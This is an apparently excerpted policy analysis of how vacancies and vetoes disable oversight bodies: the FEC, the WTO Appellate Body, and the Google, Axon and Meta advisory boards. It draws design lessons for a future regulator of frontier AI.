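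Congress can still choose between these outcomes. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum, which would let the Senate stop an agency by refusing to confirm nominees. Congress could also require a supermajority, so that the president's party would need at least one vote from the other party on a commission balanced between the two. Such rules might prevent an agency from acting quickly, "or at all". The president's party can seek that vote only if the other party still has members on the commission. If a president dismisses them all, the remaining members can't meet a supermajority requirement that counts every authorized seat, and the agency can't do anything.

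### Four votes out of six

Congress created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, with six commissioners. No more than three may belong to one party, and it takes four votes to open an enforcement case, issue a rule or give a formal advisory opinion (Garrett, *Federal Election Commission*, 2025). A party with three seats therefore needs the vote of at least one commissioner from outside the party to take any of these actions.

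The law requires four votes for these decisions, regardless of vacancies. With six commissioners in office, three can block a decision. With five, two can block it, and with four, any one can. With only three in office, the commission cannot make these decisions, so in practice four is also the quorum.

The rule had its clearest effect after October 2025, when the only two remaining commissioners, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, were both Democrats and could not enforce campaign law against anyone. If the law had required two thirds of sitting members, they could have enforced it against both parties in the months before the 2026 midterm elections.

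The limit on party membership is easier to get around than the four-vote rule. Steven Walther, a commissioner until 2022, identified as an independent but often voted with the Democrats. A president could try to get a fourth vote by nominating a sympathetic independent to a seat that would normally go to the other party, although the Senate could reject the nominee.

Congress originally gave the president, the Senate's leadership and the Speaker of the House two appointments each to the Federal Election Commission. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1976, holding that Congress may not appoint such officials, and the president has nominated all six commissioners since then. Congressional leaders customarily suggest names, but the president can leave every vacancy open by not nominating anyone.

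### Counting the deadlocks

Estimates of how often the FEC deadlocks depend on what counts as a deadlock. *Supplemental Responses*, which three Republican commissioners gave Congress in 2023 (Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor), covers 451 enforcement matters that the commission had discussed in closed session since April 2019 and finished with by May 2023. In 289 of them, or 64 per cent, no position got four supporters on at least one vote. In 64 matters, or 14 per cent, this happened on every substantive vote.

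The three commissioners argued that the first figure greatly overstates the problem, because a commissioner may propose a motion that is certain to fail just to record a preference, and the commission may then agree on something else. The figures also omit 168 matters that commissioners settled by a single written vote without discussion. Including those reduces the two shares to 47 and 10 per cent. These objections are fair, and the share of matters that split on every vote is the better measure. Even so, the commission failed to agree on anything of substance in roughly one matter in ten.

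The yearly figures also suggest that vacancies made agreement harder. From April to December 2019, the commission split on every substantive vote in 24 per cent of the matters it discussed. Until it lost its quorum at the end of August, it had only four members, so each had a veto. In 2021 and 2022, with all six seats filled, the share was about 13 per cent. The commissioners and the cases had changed too, and the 2019 figure covers only 85 matters, so vacancies may not explain the whole difference.

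Deadlocks were rarer in earlier years. The Washington Times (2012) reported that the commission held 2,600 enforcement votes in the four years to 2007 and deadlocked on 1 per cent of them. In the next four years it voted on only 760 cases and deadlocked on more than 13 per cent. The law did not change, so the four-vote rule alone cannot explain the increase. The commissioners had presumably become less willing to vote with the other party.

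A deadlock can prevent even a preliminary step. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023) reports that in June 2023 the commission split over whether to invite public comment on a petition for rules about deepfakes in campaign advertisements. Lindenbaum, then the chair, doubted that the commission had authority to make such rules but voted to invite comment. The commission invited comments on a revised petition that August.

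### Why holdover did not keep the seats filled

FEC commissioners serve a single six-year term and may stay until a successor takes office. Ellen Weintraub's term, for example, ended in April 2007, and she was still serving when Trump dismissed her in January 2025. Even with this rule, the commission lost its quorum for the first time in 2008 and has lost it three more times since 2019.

| Period without a quorum | Length | Departure that ended the quorum | How it returned |
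|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2019 to 5 June 2020 | About nine months | Matthew Petersen resigned | Trey Trainor took office |
| 3 July to mid-December 2020 | More than five months | Caroline Hunter resigned | The Senate confirmed three commissioners |
| From 1 May 2025 | 19 months by 7 December 2026 | Allen Dickerson resigned | Two nominees awaiting a Senate vote that day |

Together these periods make up more than a third of the time since the start of 2019.

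Holdover applies only when a term expires, and it allows a commissioner to stay but does not require it. Garrett (2023), an earlier edition of the same report, traces the first two gaps to resignations. Petersen's term had already expired when he left, and holdover had preserved the quorum until then. Sean Cooksey resigned in January 2025 to work for Vice President Vance, and Trump dismissed Weintraub eleven days later, though some members of Congress disputed the dismissal. Dickerson could have stayed after his term ended on 30 April but chose to leave that day, so the commission lost its quorum. Trainor left in October to run for Congress.

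Holdover may even have made the gaps more likely. The law staggers the terms so that two end every other year, but it does not require the president to nominate anyone when they do. As long as commissioners stay on, a president can put off replacing them without visible harm. A commission can then depend on several people whose terms ended years ago and who may leave at any time. Holdover commissioners are also less secure than those within their terms, because the president can end their service by getting a successor confirmed.

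Trump waited more than nine months after the Federal Election Commission (FEC) lost its quorum before choosing two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026 (NOTUS, *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*, 2026). The Senate Rules Committee did not advance them until 1 December, in a party-line vote (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026). The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December on a package of more than 100 nominees that included both, and Greenwood thought confirmation likely (*FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, 2026). Democrats had won control of the next Senate in November, and former Republican commissioners had warned that a Democratic majority could block Trump's nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*,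 2026).

Their confirmation would give the FEC four commissioners, two from each party, and every important decision would have to be unanimous. Broussard acknowledged to NOTUS that getting to four votes would take additional work. Filling the last two seats would make deadlock less likely, since a decision could then pass with two commissioners opposed.

### Who gains when enforcement stops

The FEC's staff continued to publish campaign finance reports, receive complaints and recommend which ones to pursue. But according to Broussard's *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026), the commission could not resolve enforcement cases or audits, make rules, give advisory opinions or litigate most lawsuits. In April 2026, its lawyers had to tell a court in the *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) that they had no authority to argue the merits of a case against the commission.

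Such a stoppage benefits anyone with a complaint pending against them. Greenwood reported that by December 2026 more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Once that limit passes, the commission cannot impose a penalty, so the lack of a quorum has the same effect as a decision to drop the case, but no member has to vote for it or give reasons.

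Campaigns that want to follow the law are worse off because they cannot get a binding answer to a new question. In July 2026, two congressmen, one from each party, asked the commission for help with a concern about artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). The commission could not make a rule in response.

The loss of a quorum also shifts power within the government. While the FEC cannot act, the only federal enforcement left is the Justice Department's prosecution of campaign finance crimes. The department's head answers to the president, so one party's leader controls enforcement, which the commission was designed to avoid.

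Some of the damage may last after the quorum returns. In its latest financial report, the FEC estimated that it had lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through staff departures in the 2026 fiscal year. Investigators have a reason to look for other work when nobody can decide their cases. The new commissioners will have a large backlog and fewer experienced staff to help clear it.

### The case for a high threshold

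Many Republicans regard the FEC's deadlocks as a sign that it is working properly. A governing party could use campaign investigations and fines to weaken its rivals, and requiring a vote from outside that party makes this much harder. When House Democrats complained about gridlock, Republicans answered that changing the commission's size and partisan balance would make its decisions more political, according to Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023).

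The Washington Examiner opinion article *Is FEC deadlock good or not?* adds that ties normally make up less than 5 per cent of substantive votes, though they have at times reached 20 to 30 per cent. It also says that some longtime critics of the four-vote rule came to value bipartisan enforcement once Trump was in a position to reshape the commission. This suggests that people judge a threshold differently when their opponents may soon control the body, though it does not prove the rule is right. A full commission can still agree on a good deal. Covington's *FEC Year in Review 2024* (2025) found common ground in 2024 on the use of campaign funds and on modernising regulations, although the commissioners remained divided over how much evidence should be needed to open an investigation.

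Critics reply that the rule also protects politicians from justified enforcement. Joseph Morelle, a Democratic congressman, said that the commission's nonpartisan staff had found reason to believe a violation occurred in 26 of 56 matters involving Trump, and that Republican commissioners voted down all 26. The staff could sometimes have been wrong, and a finding at that stage only opens an investigation. But a bloc that rejects every such recommendation about its own party's leader is hard to distinguish from one that is protecting him. Adav Noti, a former general counsel of the FEC, said in WBHM's *The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members* that the commission had been accomplishing little of value even with all its seats filled.

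The FEC requires four votes to impose a penalty, open an investigation or invite public comment. The defence of this rule is persuasive for penalties, where a partisan majority could do serious harm to an opponent. It is weaker for the other two steps, because they can be reversed and do not punish anyone. An AI overseer could require broad agreement before it fines a company but let fewer members demand documents or order tests.

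The defence also does not justify leaving seats empty. Requiring four votes out of six is meant to make members of different parties agree, which requires members from both parties. When only two Democrats are left, the rule still prevents them from abusing their power, but the commission cannot enforce the law.

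## The World Trade Organization's appeals body

A president and a Senate majority can restore the Federal Election Commission's quorum, but any one of the more than 160 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can block appointments to its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes between governments. The United States has blocked them since 2017, and the body has had no members since November 2020.

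### Seven seats and a veto for every government

A government that accuses another of breaking WTO rules takes its complaint to a panel, usually of three people. Either side may then appeal on points of law. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the treaty that governs this process, the Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each appeal. Members serve four-year terms and may be reappointed once. Three of the first seven members, chosen by lottery, had two-year terms instead, which staggered the expiry dates.

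The Dispute Settlement Body, which includes every WTO government, appoints the appeals body's seven members by consensus. Consensus means that no government present formally objects, so one government can block an appointment that all the others support. Governments that are absent or silent count as agreeing.

The default is reversed for rulings and complaints. A ruling takes effect unless every government, including the winner, agrees to reject it. A complaint goes to a panel unless every government agrees to block it, although the accused government can delay this by one meeting. The US did so on 24 November 2026, when Brazil requested a panel on new American import duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). If the two sides cannot agree within 20 days on who should sit on a panel, either can ask the WTO's Director-General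 to choose.

The treaty obliges governments to fill vacancies on the Appellate Body "as they arise", but it sets no deadline and gives nobody the power to appoint members if governments fail to agree. A government that loses a dispute can therefore block the appointment of the people who would hear the appeal, even though it can't block the ruling itself.

### From seven members to none

The US had used its veto before. In 2016, under President Obama, it opposed a second term for Seung Wha Chang because of rulings he had helped make. The treaty keeps individual members' opinions anonymous, but this did not protect him. Governments later agreed on candidates for the seats the US had held up under Obama, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under President Trump, the US refused to let the selection process start, so it made no difference who the candidates were. The Biden administration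 continued the block, according to the Wikipedia article *Appellate Body*.

| Date | Change | Sitting members |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | | 7 |
| By October 2017 | Two seats fall vacant | 5 |
| December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche's second term ends | 4 |
| September 2018 | Shree Servansing's first term ends | 3 |
| December 2019 | Ujal Singh Bhatia's and Thomas Graham's second terms end | 1 |
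| November 2020 | Hong Zhao's first term ends | 0 |

Intellectual Property Watch (2017) warned that four members would be dangerously close to the minimum of three needed to hear an appeal. In August 2018, the US refused Servansing a second term (Raja, 2018, *US blocks AB member Servansing's reappointment*), leaving exactly three. *The WTO in 2019* (Sacerdoti, Von Appen and colleagues, 2020) reports that ten appeals were still pending when two more terms ended in December 2019.

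Zhao's term began in December 2016 and nobody has joined since, so the body was empty four years later. Any government with a veto over appointments and reappointments can empty a body this way within one term. Staggering the terms slowed the decline and gave more than two years' warning, but the other governments could not use that time without American agreement. The European Union (EU), China and others proposed changes to the treaty in late 2018, and a New Zealand ambassador, David Walker, offered a compromise on the last day before the body stopped working. Neither satisfied the US.

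### The American complaints

The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) set out the American case. The treaty forbids rulings that add to governments' obligations or reduce their rights. The US argued that the Appellate Body had done both through "persistent overreaching", by giving opinions on questions it did not need to answer, reopening panels' findings of fact, and telling panels to treat its earlier rulings as binding precedent. The US also objected in principle to obeying a rule imposed by "three individuals sitting in Geneva" without Congress's approval.

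Some of the disputed rulings limited American tariffs. For example, the Appellate Body prohibited "zeroing". Officials who use this method ignore sales above fair value when they calculate how far below fair value a foreign company sells its goods. The US considers zeroing a common-sense method that no WTO agreement bans. The US had more at stake than any other government because more than a quarter of all WTO disputes had challenged American measures.

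The US also complained about delays. The treaty allows 90 days for an appeal. Appeals took about that long on average until 2011, but the average then rose to about 133 days, excluding some very large aircraft disputes. No appeal filed between May 2014 and early 2017 met the deadline.

Another complaint concerned members who finished cases after their terms had ended. The treaty has no holdover rule, so the Appellate Body wrote a limited one, Rule 15, into its working procedures. With the body's permission, former members could complete appeals they had already begun, but not take new ones. Some continued for more than a year, and one joined a case three days before leaving office. The US argued that only governments could extend a term. It also saw a conflict of interest, because former members earned fees for as long as their cases lasted.

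China defended Rule 15 as a way to preserve the rotation of members that the treaty requires. The Appellate Body argued that the rule helped it work efficiently and that other international tribunals had similar rules. The US replied that those tribunals' rules came from their founding documents. For example, judges of the International Court of Justice stay until they are replaced because governments agreed to that in the court's statute.

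The US has the stronger argument about Rule 15. India raised a similar objection in 1996, though it understood the practical need for the rule. Judges in Delaware and Washington have likewise refused to let depleted boards use a procedural rule to get around a limit on their powers. But the US made the problem worse by blocking appointments, because a body with few members needs its former members more.

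The wider charge that the body overreached is harder to judge. Some other governments agreed with parts of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. The body's defenders replied that it lacked resources and that WTO agreements are often vague, so applying them requires interpretation.

### The reply, and a vote nobody has called

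Since November 2017 a group of governments, which has grown from 23 to 132, has asked at every regular meeting for the selection process to begin. Colombia presented the group's request for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026, and the US refused again, citing 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. Colombia answered that governments have a duty to fill vacancies and that talks about reform are no reason to stop the body from working. The US does not accept that the body should operate fully while those talks continue.

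Both sides can cite the treaty, which creates a duty to fill the seats but also lets any government object. They also disagree about who should be at a disadvantage during the talks, since filling the seats would take away much of the US's leverage and keeping them empty leaves the other governments without appeals.

The 132 governments might be able to get around the veto. They all also sit on the WTO's General Council, which can decide by majority vote unless the agreements provide otherwise. Pan (2025), in *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body*, reviews the legal dispute over whether the Council could appoint members this way. Geraldo Vidigal argues that the consensus rule still applies if governments move the decision to the Council, and that the rule's purpose may be to keep out anyone a government finds unacceptable. Henry Gao replies that the rule applies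 only when governments meet as the Dispute Settlement Body. Pan thinks a vote would be lawful and suggests appointing fewer than seven people to show that the vote was an emergency measure.

Governments have shown little interest. Many worry that a vote would weaken the habit of deciding by consensus and reduce their leverage over reform. The US pays more into the WTO's budget than any other government, and it might try to block the Appellate Body's funding and refuse to take part in its cases. These are good reasons for caution, since an appeals body that the US ignored could not settle the many disputes that involve the US. Pan's smaller body would have only three members, so a single departure would stop it.

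### Appeals to an empty body

An appeal suspends a panel's ruling until the appeal is over. Because nobody is left to hear appeals, most governments that lose before a panel can now suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Before the vacancies, no single government could stop a ruling from taking effect.

Ten appeals were pending in December 2019. The number had risen to 29 by October 2023, according to The Japan Times (2023), and to 31 when Pan wrote in December 2024. *Appellate Body* gives 32 for April 2025. The US has since filed another, so the total is at least 33 unless some governments have withdrawn theirs.

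That American appeal concerned tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act that reward companies for using domestic content. A panel ruled on 30 January 2026 that the credits broke WTO rules (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). The US appealed in February, the same month it blocked appointments for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

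Other governments have also taken advantage of the empty seats. The Japan Times listed China, India, Indonesia, South Korea and four others, including the US, as having stalled cases. The American veto therefore protects any government that loses a case, including some that want the seats filled.

Panels still have work, however. Governments began 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 in 2024, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). A panel's report can also help two governments negotiate even if it never takes effect. China and Türkiye have repeatedly postponed a decision on a July 2026 report about Turkish measures on electric vehicles while they look for a settlement.

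IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* found that panels have kept following the Appellate Body's earlier rulings. So emptying the seats has not removed the precedents the US dislikes, and no appeals body is left to reverse them.

### A standby body for those who join

In April 2020, 16 participants, counting the EU as one, created a replacement called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). *Multiparty Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reproduces their founding statement. The participants promised to use arbitration for appeals in disputes with one another. They did not need American consent because the WTO treaty already lets governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree.

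Cambodia joined the MPIA in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members, which account for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). They include the EU and its member states, China, Japan, Britain and Brazil. The US, India, Indonesia and South Korea are not on the list in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026). Of the eight governments that The Japan Times named, only China and Pakistan have joined. The MPIA's main weakness is that a government can stay out if it wants to keep the option of appealing into the void.

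The participants maintain a pool of ten arbitrators, and a random draw decides which three hear an appeal. In June 2025, another random draw selected five arbitrators for replacement, though the participants reappointed one of them and chose four new people (*MPIA Update*, 2025). They make these appointments by consensus, so any participant could block one. But every participant has chosen to keep appeals available, and the pool can lose seven people and still hear a case, while the Appellate Body could lose only four.

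The MPIA appears to have produced only two awards in six years. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, described how it works after the first award, and Aceris Law, a law firm, reported in July 2025 on what appears to be the second. This count may understate the arrangement's effect, because a government that cannot block a panel's ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body unable to hear the case has more reason to accept the ruling or settle.

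The participants may have to rely on the temporary replacement for a long time. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years and hope that the MPIA will eventually cover every WTO member. Van den Bossche is not a neutral observer, since his former seat on the Appellate Body has been empty since 2017, but recent events support the forecast. Lari-Williams (2026), in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, describes dispute settlement reform as a "footnote" at the WTO's ministerial conference in March 2026.

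The participants agreed on their standby body four months after the original appeals body had stopped working. By then, they could bind only the members that chose to join. If the 1995 treaty had provided for a standby body, it would have covered the US as well.

### Unanimous appointments to an AI body

An international AI body would have the same weakness if every government had to approve each appointment. A country whose companies were building the most capable models could block replacements as members' terms ended, without leaving the treaty or openly defying a ruling.

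Requiring unanimous appointments prevents a majority of governments from filling the body with its allies. Countries with leading AI companies may also refuse to join without some say over who judges them. These are reasons to let a government reject particular candidates, but the US has gone much further by refusing to consider anyone. An AI treaty could allow each government a limited number of objections and then let a named official choose, as the WTO's Director-General does for panels.

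A holdover rule in the treaty would also help. If Appellate Body members had been able to stay until their successors arrived, the American veto alone could not have emptied the seats, although members could still have resigned. But when appointments require unanimity, a government that likes the sitting members can use a holdover rule to keep them in office by blocking their successors, so the rule needs a time limit.

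The treaty should also settle what happens to a decision if nobody can hear the appeal. In October 2026, WTO governments discussed making panel reports final, which would stop losing governments from blocking a ruling by appealing to a body with no members. Under an AI treaty, an order to delay a model's release could similarly stay in force until an appeals body can review it. A company might then lose months of sales to a mistaken order, but if an appeal suspended the order, the company could release the model's weights while the appeals body had no members.

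## Technology advisory boards and mass resignation

Members of a company's advisory board can empty it by resigning in protest, whereas the WTO's appeals body emptied because the United States blocked replacements. Such an advisory board can't approve or veto a product, so its vacancies don't change what the company may do, though they can embarrass it. Resignations helped end AI advisory boards at Google in 2019 and at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, in 2022. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, and its members have stayed despite two public campaigns urging them to quit.

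### Google's council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside advisers on AI, including a philosopher, a retired diplomat and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, promised four meetings that year and a public report. Within a week Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist, resigned, writing that the council was not the "right forum", according to Mobile World Live. Time reported that Google employees petitioned against another member. On 4 April, Google added a note to its original announcement saying it was ending the council.

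The seven remaining members of Google's council would have met any ordinary quorum. But Google had created the council and could abolish it, so rules on vacancies would not have kept it going.

Acquisti's resignation drew attention to the council's problems, but the petition probably did more to end it. Neither made Google's decisions about AI more open to outside review. The petitioners wanted Google to remove one member, but Google dissolved the whole council, dropped its planned report, and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

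### Nine resignations at Axon

Axon's AI ethics board had some influence during its three years. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the departing members credited the board with helping to keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

A few weeks before members resigned, Axon's advisory board voted 8–4 against a small trial of Taser-armed drones. Police would have used the drones only in situations where they might otherwise have used a gun. Members knew that Axon could ignore this advice, so they also specified the controls a trial would need and began writing a public report.

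On 2 June 2022, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much broader plan to place armed drones in schools and other public places and use AI surveillance to decide when to activate them. Barry Friedman, who chaired the ethics board, later said that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult it first, as its operating principles required (The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023)). Smith argued that the drones could save lives and that the public should discuss the idea, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

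Nine members resigned on 6 June. Published figures for the board's size range from 11 in Schuett and colleagues to 13 in Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). Fortune (2022) gives 12, which fits the 8–4 vote.

Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. The protest achieved its immediate aim, though the effect of the resignations is hard to separate from that of the wider public anger. EFF (2022), a digital rights group, thanked both the board members and people who had objected on social media, and described the plan as thwarted "for now". EFF was not neutral, since one of the nine worked there.

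The longer-term results were less encouraging. Later that year, Axon set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council with 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain. It was larger than the previous board but had a narrower task, which Schuett and colleagues describe as giving feedback on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens". The Markup reported that by September 2023 Axon had also bought a maker of military drones.

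### A protest that works once

Members of an advisory board can threaten to resign repeatedly, but once they resign, they lose their access to the company. Members of Axon's board had valued seeing what the company was thinking of building because they could warn the public and lawmakers early. Their resignations warned outsiders, as many unexpected resignations from company boards do, but the former members could no longer give further warnings.

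The members most willing to object are also the most likely to leave. The departing members did not say how each had voted on the trial, but if all eight opponents were among the nine who resigned, a board that had opposed the trial by two to one was left with three members who had all voted for it. At OpenAI, departures in 2023 gave the remaining directors more control over binding decisions. The remaining members of an advisory board gain no such power, but the company can still cite their approval.

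Staying also has a downside, because the company continues to benefit from the members' reputations. Axon had rejected its ethics board's advice before, and the nine members who resigned had accepted that as part of an advisory role. This time Axon also broke its promise to consult them. If they had stayed, Axon would have had little reason to keep that promise in future, so resigning was a reasonable choice even though it ended their influence.

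A threat to resign is also stronger when many members make it together. A company can quietly replace one unhappy adviser, but it would struggle to explain the loss of nine out of twelve. Members who want to use the threat effectively therefore need to agree in advance on what would make them leave.

### A board that Meta cannot dismiss

Meta's Oversight Board decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Meta must follow its decisions unless doing so could break the law, but the board's wider policy recommendations are not binding. Board member Kenji Yoshino recalled in Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino's *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (2026) that the board once ordered Meta to take down a video by Cambodia's then prime minister, Hun Sen. Members feared that Hun Sen would block Facebook in response, but Meta complied.

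Yoshino thinks the recommendations have done more good than the binding decisions, which now number more than 200. He said Meta has accepted over 75 per cent of the recommendations. The Oversight Board's web page *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024) lists 60 per cent as implemented or in progress. The lower figure may leave out recommendations that Meta has accepted but not yet acted on.

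Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already given. The trust owns a company that employs the staff and contracts with the board's members. Under the board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), members serve three-year terms, up to a total of nine years. Terms renew automatically for members who want to stay and have fulfilled their contracts. The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, not for a decision about content.

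Meta helped choose the first members of the Oversight Board but withdrew from the selection process in 2023. A committee of members now proposes candidates. If a majority of the board approves a candidate, the trustees have 30 days to appoint or reject them. Meta selects the trustees, so it still has some indirect influence over who joins.

Campaigners have twice asked members to give up these protections. In 2020, a coalition urged the American members to resign unless Facebook gave them power to act quickly against voter suppression and climate denial (Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020)). Later, after Meta changed its fact-checking and moderation policies without consulting the board, another coalition asked all members to resign (Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*).

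The members had more to lose than Axon's advisers did. If all of them had resigned, nobody could have made binding decisions or nominated successors, and only the trustees chosen by Meta would have remained. The members also had a financial reason to stay. Schuett and colleagues cite a report that members earn six-figure salaries, whereas an Axon adviser who attended both regular meetings received $15,000 a year plus expenses. Higher pay helps a board recruit people for demanding work, but it also means that members give up more income if they resign in protest.

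### Panels of five

The Oversight Board's charter allows 11 to 40 members (Oversight Board, 2023). Facebook first planned on 40, according to its *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (2019). After three years of work, the board decided that 26 was the best number, enough to staff its panels and committees even if someone fell ill (Oversight Board, 2023). In July 2026, it had 20 members (Oversight Board, 2026), half of Facebook's original plan and six fewer than the board preferred.

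The board can work with so many vacancies because only five members hear each standard case. Staff assign them at random from those available, and at least one must come from the region the post mainly affects. All five must take part and vote, and three votes decide. If one member can't attend, the panel must reschedule or find a replacement, so it can't shrink the way the US labour board's group of three did when one member's term expired.

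| Members | Source of the figure | Separate panels of five | Quorum of the full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Facebook's original plan | 8 | 21 |
| 26 | The board's preferred size in 2023 | 5 | 14 |
| 20 | Membership in July 2026 | 4 | 11 |
| 11 | Minimum in the charter | 2 | 6 |

The last column assumes that the quorum counts sitting members, since the board has no fixed number of seats.

Vacancies mainly reduce how many cases the board can hear at once. If nine of the twenty members left, the board would still have its minimum of 11 members and could fill two five-person panels. If every case needed a majority of twenty fixed seats, ten departures would prevent the board from hearing any cases. The charter doesn't specify what happens if membership falls below 11, although five people could still form a panel.

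The bylaws handle regional gaps in a similar way. Members should come from seven regions of the world. If one region has no member, the board may continue working but must fill the gap within six months. Members must also give at least 60 days' notice before resigning, so the board has time to look for a successor.

Small panels are easier to capture than the full board. Suppose eight of the twenty members form a faction. They would lose a full-board vote by 12 to 8, but they would have a majority on about 30 per cent of panels if staff drew them purely at random. To guard against this, the full board sees a panel's draft decision, and a majority of all members can send the case to a new panel. In urgent cases, the panel decides without a full-board vote.

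The safeguard also depends on who remains. If six of the faction's twelve opponents left and were not replaced, the faction would control about 66 per cent of panels. It would also have eight of the fourteen votes on the full board, enough to stop any case from going to a new panel.

### Funding until 2028

Meta could weaken the board without dismissing anyone. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases. Users can still appeal to the board directly, so not all of its cases have to come from Meta.

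In May, Meta promised enough money to keep the board running through 2028. Paolo Carozza, one of its co-chairs, welcomed the news in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. However, the promise did not extend past 2028, and according to Platformer, funding might end after that year. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, reported that Meta had not disclosed the amount. The board's budget for 2026 does not appear to be public either. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues put the board's budget at $20 million a year.

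An irrevocable trust protects the board from a sudden funding cut after an unwelcome decision, but Meta may still refuse to add money when the current funds run out. Under the bylaws, Meta uses the trust's annual reports on the board's effectiveness to decide how much to give next, so it judges whether the board that reviews its decisions deserves more funding.

Many members may also have to leave soon after the funding ends. The charter calls for staggered appointments, but 17 of the members appointed in 2020 began their second terms on the same day in April 2023. Any still serving will reach the nine-year limit in spring 2029. *Oversight Board Leadership Update* (Carozza and San Martín) confirms that two of the original co-chairs are now in their final terms as members. The board could avoid losing so many at once by recruiting successors early, but few candidates may want to join without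 knowing who will pay them.

### Design advice from 2023

Schuett and colleagues' advice on board size fits these cases fairly well. They recommend adding members as the workload grows, and most of the boards they list have about 10 to 20 members. Larger boards can examine more cases and include more kinds of expertise, but their members find it harder to discuss cases and agree. The Oversight Board's decision to stop at 26 members supports this, though its later fall to 20 may have had as much to do with money as with efficiency.

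The researchers consider the choice of first members especially important. They suggest that a special formation committee with more time and expertise than the company's directors will often be better placed to choose them. Google's council shows the risk of a bad start, since its members became controversial before they could do any work. A formation committee might have anticipated the objections, though it could not have stopped Google from abolishing the council.

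Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. Meta's board broadly follows this approach. Schuett and colleagues also consider a majority of members a natural quorum when decisions are made by simple majority, and they want boards to be able to hold emergency meetings without the company's permission. An emergency meeting would have had limited use at Axon, where the ethics board had already voted and pleaded with the company.

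The paper's advice is less useful to a board that has just lost most of its members. The paper discusses resignation as a form of protest, but not how the remaining members should fill the seats or whether they may keep making decisions. It also lists employees' threats to leave as a way to make a company follow its ethics board. Seven months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's employees used that threat against the company's own directors.

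They think an external board has the advantage that a contract can make its decisions binding, but they expect few companies to accept such a contract, and so far they have been right. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the creation of Meta's board, said in the interview with Yoshino that other platforms had considered similar boards but had not faced the same damage to their reputations. Yoshino fears that AI companies will also wait for a crisis.

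Even a willing AI company would have to adapt Meta's panels. The Oversight Board usually aims to decide within 90 days of announcing a case, and Meta can act as it chooses in the meantime. That is tolerable for most posts, which Meta can restore or remove later, but it would be too risky for releasing a model's weights. A major release should also require more than three votes out of five, so panels would be better suited to smaller, reversible decisions, such as ordering further tests.

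## A worked design for a body with power over frontier AI

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals that would let the government stop dangerous AI models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The published details mostly give the power to stop models to individual officials rather than a board.

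### One official in charge

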